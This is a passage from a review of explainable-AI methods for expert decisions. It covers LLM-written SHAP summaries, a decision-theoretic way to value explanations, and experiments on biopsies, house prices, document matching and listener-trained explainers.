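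The third kind of sentence isn't always wrong. The ore crusher's software contains a physical model of how ore breaks, so when the text says that the machine need not crush as hard to make a coarser product, it describes something the software calculates. The liver model has only learned patterns from patient records and contains no theory of what enzymes do. How much expert knowledge a text can attribute to a model therefore depends on how the developers built the model. Even the ore crusher's text makes an unsupported claim when it describes the changes as "stable", since SHAP scores cannot show that.

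Added knowledge is most dangerous when the model has learned something wrong. In the mortality model that Chen and colleagues studied, higher systolic blood pressure lowered the predicted risk of death. A doctor who saw that on a plain SHAP chart would probably, and rightly, be suspicious. But a language model could easily make it sound reasonable, for example by writing that the patient's blood pressure shows good circulation. The doctor would find that text easier to accept than the chart and would lose a useful warning. GPT-4V made this kind of mistake with the harmless mole in the melanoma experiment.

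### Checking and labelling the text

ContextualSHAP adds a "guard prompt", which instructs the language model to present its output as an explanation of a prediction, not as a diagnosis. The prompt also defines the symbols in the chart, because ChatGPT had sometimes confused the average prediction with the patient's own. For the liver patient, the prediction was 0.76 and the scores in the text add up to 0.62. If the features left out of the text contributed little, the average prediction was about 0.14, and mistaking it for the patient's own would make a high-risk patient look fairly safe.

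A prompt makes such errors less likely, but someone still has to check the output. Darm and colleagues likewise tell GPT-5 only to translate the scores, not to reason about physics. Their three experts thought the explanations were accurate, but the researchers did not formally compare the text with the scores.

The safest approach is to use a template, as Rossberg and colleagues did. Their program states the prediction, lists the features that support it in order of importance, and then lists those that count against it, so it cannot invent a reason. However, the sentences are stiff, and a template repeats any error in its data. One example in their first paper gives a phone company customer's tenure as 6,487.79 without a unit, which would be more than 500 years if it were in months.

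If developers want more natural text, they can have a program extract each feature, value, direction and score in the text and compare them with the model's inputs and the SHAP results. The program should flag anything that was not an input, which would catch the reference to alcohol. It should also check that the scores and the average prediction add up to the patient's prediction, allowing for rounding and omitted features. But a text could pass these checks and still give an invented reason for a correct score, like the remark about ALT.

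To find out how often this happens, developers could give the language model altered scores. For example, they could reverse the sign for GGT, so that a high level appears to lower the risk of liver disease. A faithful translation would report this plainly, and perhaps add that it is medically surprising. If the text still describes GGT as raising the risk, or includes an invented medical reason for the lower risk, the language model is using what it learned in training instead of the scores. Developers could also give the features neutral names such as "test 1". Any medical explanation that then disappears must have come from the names and not from the scores.

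The screen can include useful medical knowledge but should label it separately. One section, "What the model used", could contain only the inputs, the prediction and the scores. Another, "Medical background", could give normal ranges and common causes of abnormal results, with sources a doctor can check. A third could list important facts the model did not have, such as trends, alcohol use or current medication. This third section may be the most useful when the doctor is deciding whether to overrule the prediction, because it shows where she has information the model lacked.

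Labels may not be enough, since most respondents in the survey by Kaur and colleagues misunderstood the charts despite having a tutorial. A simple test of the labels would be to show doctors the liver explanation and ask whether the model had information about the patient's drinking.

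## Designing and testing explanations for a particular decision

Normal ranges, plainer units and written summaries all start from the scores and try to make them easier to use. A developer can also start by asking what the expert has to decide and where she goes wrong, and then choose what to show her. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) show how to calculate, before running an experiment, how much an explanation could improve such a decision.

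### The most an explanation could be worth

The method requires a researcher to define the decision as a set of actions, a set of possible states of the world with their probabilities, and a number, called the utility, for how good each action is in each state. The person deciding receives signals about the state, such as a patient's data, a model's prediction and an explanation.

The main example is a doctor who must decide whether to biopsy a patient. A biopsy has a utility of 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Not doing a biopsy has a fixed utility in between. If that utility is, say, 0.5, a biopsy is worthwhile only if the probability of disease is above 0.5.

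Suppose 30 per cent of patients have the disease. A doctor who treats all patients alike gets an average of 0.3 by biopsying everyone and 0.5 by biopsying no one, so the best she can do is 0.5. Now suppose the patients' data separate a high-risk quarter, whose probability of disease is 0.8, from the rest, whose probability is about 0.133. Biopsying only the high-risk quarter pays

$$0.25\times0.8+0.75\times0.5=0.575$$

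The improvement of 0.075 is the theoretical value of explanation. In general, for actions $a$, states $s$, utility $u$ and patient data $x$, it is

$$\Delta=\mathbb E_x\Bigl[\max_a \mathbb E[u(a,s)\mid x]\Bigr]-\max_a \mathbb E[u(a,s)]$$

The first term is the average payoff from choosing the best action for each patient, and the second is the average payoff from choosing the best single action for everyone. If a doctor now biopsies no one, an explanation built from these data could add at most 0.075 to the average payoff. The figure depends only on the decision and the data, so a researcher can calculate it before choosing an explanation method. If it is tiny, a different decision would be better to study.

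Information that would not change the doctor's action has no value by this measure. Suppose a blood value divides the low-risk patients into two equal groups with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.217. Neither reaches 0.5, so the doctor would not act on either group. A chart showing this difference could be perfectly faithful to the model and still be of no use for this decision.

### Why an ideal doctor would gain nothing

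Imagine a doctor who has all the patient's data and the model's prediction, and who knows exactly how often each combination of the two goes with disease. The software computes SHAP or LIME scores from the same data and prediction, so the scores $z$ cannot change her estimate:

$$p(s\mid x,\hat y,z)=p(s\mid x,\hat y)$$

Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove that the doctor's best average payoff is the same with or without the explanation. LIME's random sampling does not change this, because the draws are unrelated to the patient's disease. If she has all of the model's inputs, she does not need the prediction either.

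No real doctor is like this, and anyone who expects an explanation to help her assumes that she uses her information imperfectly. She may overlook an important blood value until a chart draws her attention to it. Or she may have a good idea of the risks but choose badly under pressure, and the chart may help her decide whether to adopt the model's prediction. She could check whether the top features make medical sense, though this is not a reliable test. Someone who knows nothing about the disease or the model cannot make that check and would need something more direct, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

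People leave a lot of information unused. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, reanalysed an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The model's predictions contained about 65 per cent of the value that an ideal decision-maker could get from all the available information, while people's unaided judgements contained about 15 per cent. When people saw the predictions, their judgements contained only about 30 per cent, less than half as much as the predictions alone.

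### Comparing real people with the ideal

Suppose a doctor biopsies 60 per cent of the high-risk patients without an explanation and 80 per cent with one, and biopsies 10 per cent of the others in both cases.

| Who decides | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Someone who never does a biopsy | 0.500 |
| The doctor without the explanation | 0.5175 |
| The doctor with the explanation | 0.5325 |
| An ideal decision-maker with the patients' data | 0.575 |

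The gain of 0.015 is the behavioural value of the explanation, which an experiment measures when it randomly assigns people to see an explanation or not. The doctor could have gained at most 0.0575, so the explanation produced about a quarter of the possible improvement.

That maximum of 0.0575 is the human-complementary value. The researcher calculates it by subtracting what an ideal decision-maker could achieve from the doctor's decisions alone from 0.575. Here the ideal decision-maker would follow her decisions, because 58 per cent of the patients she biopsies have the disease. The method measures what information is missing from the doctor's decisions, so it can overlook a doctor who uses information badly. If a doctor biopsied every low-risk patient and no high-risk ones, an ideal decision-maker who saw only those decisions could do the reverse and get 0.575, so the human-complementary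 value would be zero even though the doctor badly needs help.

These comparisons can make a null result easier to interpret. If doctors already use nearly all the relevant information, an explanation can add little, so finding no improvement in their decisions isn't evidence against it. If they miss much of that information and their decisions still don't improve, the explanation is more likely to be the problem.

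### Chest X-rays and two earlier experiments

Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied the biopsy payoffs to hospital records with chest X-rays. They counted patients as having heart disease if their blood test results exceeded the limits for their age, and trained a model to predict this from the X-ray. Using the patient data well could improve the average payoff by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline, so an explanation could potentially help with this decision.

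They compared LIME and SHAP with two explanations that show another patient, either the most similar patient for whom the model made the same prediction or the most similar one for whom it made the opposite prediction. An ideal decision-maker who saw only the explanation would do better with either similar patient than with LIME or SHAP scores. But every explanation contained much less information than the patient data, so a doctor would still have to get most of the benefit from the data.

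No doctor took part, and the researchers produced the "human decisions" by applying a fixed rule to findings in radiologists' reports. The explanations added little to these decisions, while the patient data could still add about 0.12. The data could add about as much for someone who knew nothing about the individual patients, so the rule's decisions may have contained very little relevant information. The radiologists had not been writing about biopsies, so their reports are a poor guide to what a doctor deciding on a biopsy would miss. The researchers also had to group similar X-rays for the comparison, because every X-ray is unique and an ideal decision-maker would otherwise seem to predict perfectly by memorising each patient.

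Guo, Ustun and Hullman's reanalysis of two earlier experiments includes people's decisions. In one experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Their accuracy was 10 percentage points higher when they saw heatmaps of the words that mattered to a model, and 8 points higher when they saw similar reviews. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed accuracy by no more than about 2 points in either direction. Guo, Ustun and Hullman found that the explanations in the second experiment added almost no information to people's own judgements, and they argue that their method would have predicted the failure.

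However, the hotel experiment also included heatmaps that highlighted random words, and these raised accuracy by 7 points. Random highlighting contains no information about whether a review is fake, so a test of information content would have rejected it. The framework can accommodate this result, because it counts anything that helps people make better use of the review itself as a benefit. But that means low information content is not a safe reason to reject an explanation before trying it with people. Guo, Ustun and Hullman themselves warn that ranking explanations by information content may not match how well they work in practice.

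### Highlighting what people miss

*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) suggests that explanations could draw attention to information that the model's predictions reflect but people's decisions do not. Guo, Wu and colleagues turned this idea into a version of SHAP called ILIV-SHAP. Ordinary SHAP divides the model's output among the features, whereas ILIV-SHAP divides the amount by which the prediction could improve a decision already informed by a person's own judgement. A feature gets a high score if it gives the model useful information that people's judgements lack.

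In one experiment, 421 people each estimated the prices of 12 houses on their own and then revised their estimates after seeing a model's predictions. The researchers disguised two of the six features, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y". One model used all six features, so its predictions reflected information that people could not work out. Another used only the four undisguised features. The researchers added noise to the first model's inputs, which made the two models about equally accurate.

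With the six-feature model, people who saw only its prediction reduced their average error by 5.96 percentage points. Those who also saw ordinary SHAP scores reduced it by 5.88 points, so the scores didn't help. When the display also highlighted the features with high ILIV-SHAP scores, the reduction was 6.94 points. All three groups had the same prediction, so this is fairly good evidence for designing explanations around what people miss.

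But the highlighting may have done harm with the four-feature model, which had less to add. People who saw the highlights with that model reduced their error by 5.31 points, compared with an average of 5.96 across all three groups. If the groups were of equal size, the other two averaged about 6.3. The researchers also created the gap in people's knowledge by disguising the features, and they call the experiment a proof of concept. Before using ILIV-SHAP, a hospital would have to collect judgements that doctors made without the model, about patients whose outcomes the hospital knows.

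### Matching papers with reviewers

A tool designed for one decision need not explain the model at all. Academic conferences use software to suggest reviewers for each submitted paper, and a senior academic then chooses from the suggestions. *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied a simpler version of this choice. In the study, 271 people recruited online received a short summary and three news articles, each with a similarity score from a model, and had to pick the article that matched the summary.

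In the hard questions, all three articles covered similar stories and only a small detail distinguished the right one. The article with the highest similarity score was right only a third of the time. People who saw only the scores were right 46.6 per cent of the time. Adding SHAP highlights of the words that raised or lowered the score reduced this to 35.2 per cent. The researchers' own tool highlighted the sentences in each article closest in meaning to each sentence of the summary, and marked exact matches more strongly. People who used it were right 58.6 per cent of the time and took about nine seconds less per question than people with the scores alone.

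One question shows why. Its summary mentioned rising river levels after a volcanic eruption, a detail that only the right article contained. The matching tool highlighted that passage, but SHAP did not visibly highlight it, because SHAP marks whatever affects the model's score and the model was bad at telling these articles apart. Most people in every group, including the SHAP group, still said the highlights had helped them.

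The researchers designed both the tool and the questions. For many questions, they added a detail to the summary so that only one article could match, which suits a tool that looks for matching details. Choosing a reviewer is less clear-cut because the best person for a paper may never have written a sentence similar to one in it. The experiment shows that SHAP can harm people's performance on a task where a simple comparison of texts improves it, but it did not test either method on choosing reviewers.

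Such tests take time to organise, so Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, propose screening explanations first with simulated users. A researcher trains a separate model, the simulated user, on everything a person would see, including the explanation, and measures how often it finds the right answer. In the fraud-review setting, simulated users gave the same discouraging results as the analysts. But this method measures only the information in the display. A notice that the model is often wrong for elderly patients contains nothing about a particular patient's disease, yet it could lead a doctor to examine that patient more carefully. Chen and Talwalkar accept that simulated users cannot replace real ones.

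### Similar patients and opposite predictions

Doctors often reason from earlier cases, so showing them similar patients seems a natural way to explain a prediction. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, Hou and Wang (2025) surveyed 32 clinicians, about three quarters of them nurses, on a model that predicts from an admission note whether a patient will die in hospital. The clinicians saw LIME highlights, highlights based on the model's attention weights, three similar past patients, and reasons written by GPT-4.

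More clinicians said that seeing similar patients increased their trust than said the same about either kind of highlighting, and seven found similar patients clinically helpful, for example in planning treatment. Yet similar patients were their least preferred option for real use. Fifteen ranked the written reasons first and 12 ranked LIME first. Fourteen wanted the similar patients improved, for instance by matching them more closely on the main complaint. The survey didn't ask clinicians to make decisions, so it can't show which explanation would have helped.

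Retrieving only past patients whose outcome matched the prediction was also a flaw in the design, and it matters more for decisions than for preferences. If the software predicted death, it showed three similar patients who died, even if most similar patients had survived. That could easily happen, because only about one in ten patients in the training data died. A doctor deciding whether to believe the prediction needs to see the most similar patients regardless of outcome, and how many of them survived.

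Showing the doctor a patient for whom the model made the opposite prediction, as in the chest X-ray comparison, avoids this one-sidedness. But the two patients may differ in many ways, so she cannot tell which difference changed the prediction. If she doubts one entry, a counterfactual that changes that entry is more useful, as long as it shows whether a correction would take the risk below her threshold for treatment. These arguments are reasonable, but neither the survey nor the X-ray comparison tested whether counterfactuals improve clinicians' decisions.

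### Training an explainer on its listeners

Developers could also let software learn what to say from people's reactions. Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, train one neural network, the speaker, to describe an image with a few claims from a fixed list, such as "yellow belly: yes". Another network, the listener, sees only the claims and guesses what an image classifier predicted. The method ranks possible explanations by

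$$\text{share of true claims}+\alpha\,P(\text{listener guesses the prediction})$$

True statements that something is absent count for less in the share of true claims. A larger $\alpha$ gives the listener more weight. The speaker learns from ranked pairs of explanations, and the listener then learns from the speaker's new explanations. Because the speaker needs only these rankings, developers could use real people's preferences without knowing how those people think.

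So far the training has used simulated listeners. For chest X-rays, a simulated "doctor" preferred medical terms and a simulated "patient" preferred everyday words, and the speaker learned to adapt to each. Forty people also tried to identify birds from the claims alone, choosing among five species. For the American goldfinch, 6 per cent were right when the speaker ignored the listener, 52 per cent when it was trained to help a listener, and 79 per cent when it also avoided features people find hard to judge, such as the bill. For Wilson's warbler, the corresponding figures were 44, 60 and 36 per cent. Fewer people were right when the speaker left out the bill because they needed it to recognise this species.

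This shows that training on a listener can help people guess a prediction. A doctor, however, can already see the prediction and has to decide whether to follow it. A claim may also be true of an image but describe something the classifier didn't use. If the classifier recognised a bird by its background, the speaker could still mention its yellow belly, and people would guess the species correctly. On chest X-rays, training for the listener also made the claims less accurate. Developers designing an explainer for a decision would need to reward it when people act correctly, especially when the model is wrong, and check separately that its claims describe the model.

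### When nobody agrees on the payoff

All the values in the biopsy example depend on the payoff for doing no biopsy. Doctors may disagree about that payoff because they differ in how they weigh an unnecessary procedure against a missed disease.

| Payoff for no biopsy | Best average, treating everyone alike | Best average, using the groups | Most an explanation could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 |
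| 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.425 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.575 | 0.075 |
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.725 | 0.025 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.1, everyone should have a biopsy, and at 0.9 no one should, so knowing a patient's group doesn't change the decision. Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest comparing explanations over every possible threshold for acting. If one explanation contains more useful information at all of them, it does so for any payoffs. Often neither explanation will be better at every threshold. They also propose using the lowest value over all thresholds, but in this example that is zero, because some thresholds are so extreme that no patient's data would change the decision. The people responsible for the decision therefore have to agree on a plausible range of payoffs first. The retailer in the later fraud experiment could put its costs in dollars, but a hospital has no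 common unit for comparing a missed disease with an unnecessary biopsy.

The researcher also needs to know what was true of each patient, and often only some decisions reveal this. Suppose doctors biopsy only the 10 per cent of low-risk patients who worry them most, and 60 per cent of those biopsied have the disease. A researcher who looked only at biopsied patients would estimate the probability of disease in the whole low-risk group at 0.6 instead of 0.133. She would conclude that every patient should have a biopsy, which would actually lower the average payoff to 0.3. Nagendran and colleagues studied sepsis doses, for which nobody knows the right answer even afterwards.

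Some audits can fit the framework. Guo, Ustun and Hullman trained one language model on toxic comments and another without them, then tested whether descriptions of a model's internal features helped identify which was which. Showing five features raised accuracy by 4 percentage points. However, a language model took the place of human auditors, and the researchers knew the answer because they had trained both models. A real auditor may not know what kind of fault to look for, and so may be unable to list the possible states in advance.

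A lender may want to predict defaults accurately, while a rejected loan applicant wants to find a wrong entry or challenge an unfair reason. She has to decide whether to appeal, and an explanation designed for the lender's staff may not help her. US law entitles her to the principal reasons for the refusal even if no appeal could succeed. In that case, if explanations were judged only by whether they improve decisions, one that gave her those reasons would have no value, and a false one that discouraged hopeless appeals could score higher.
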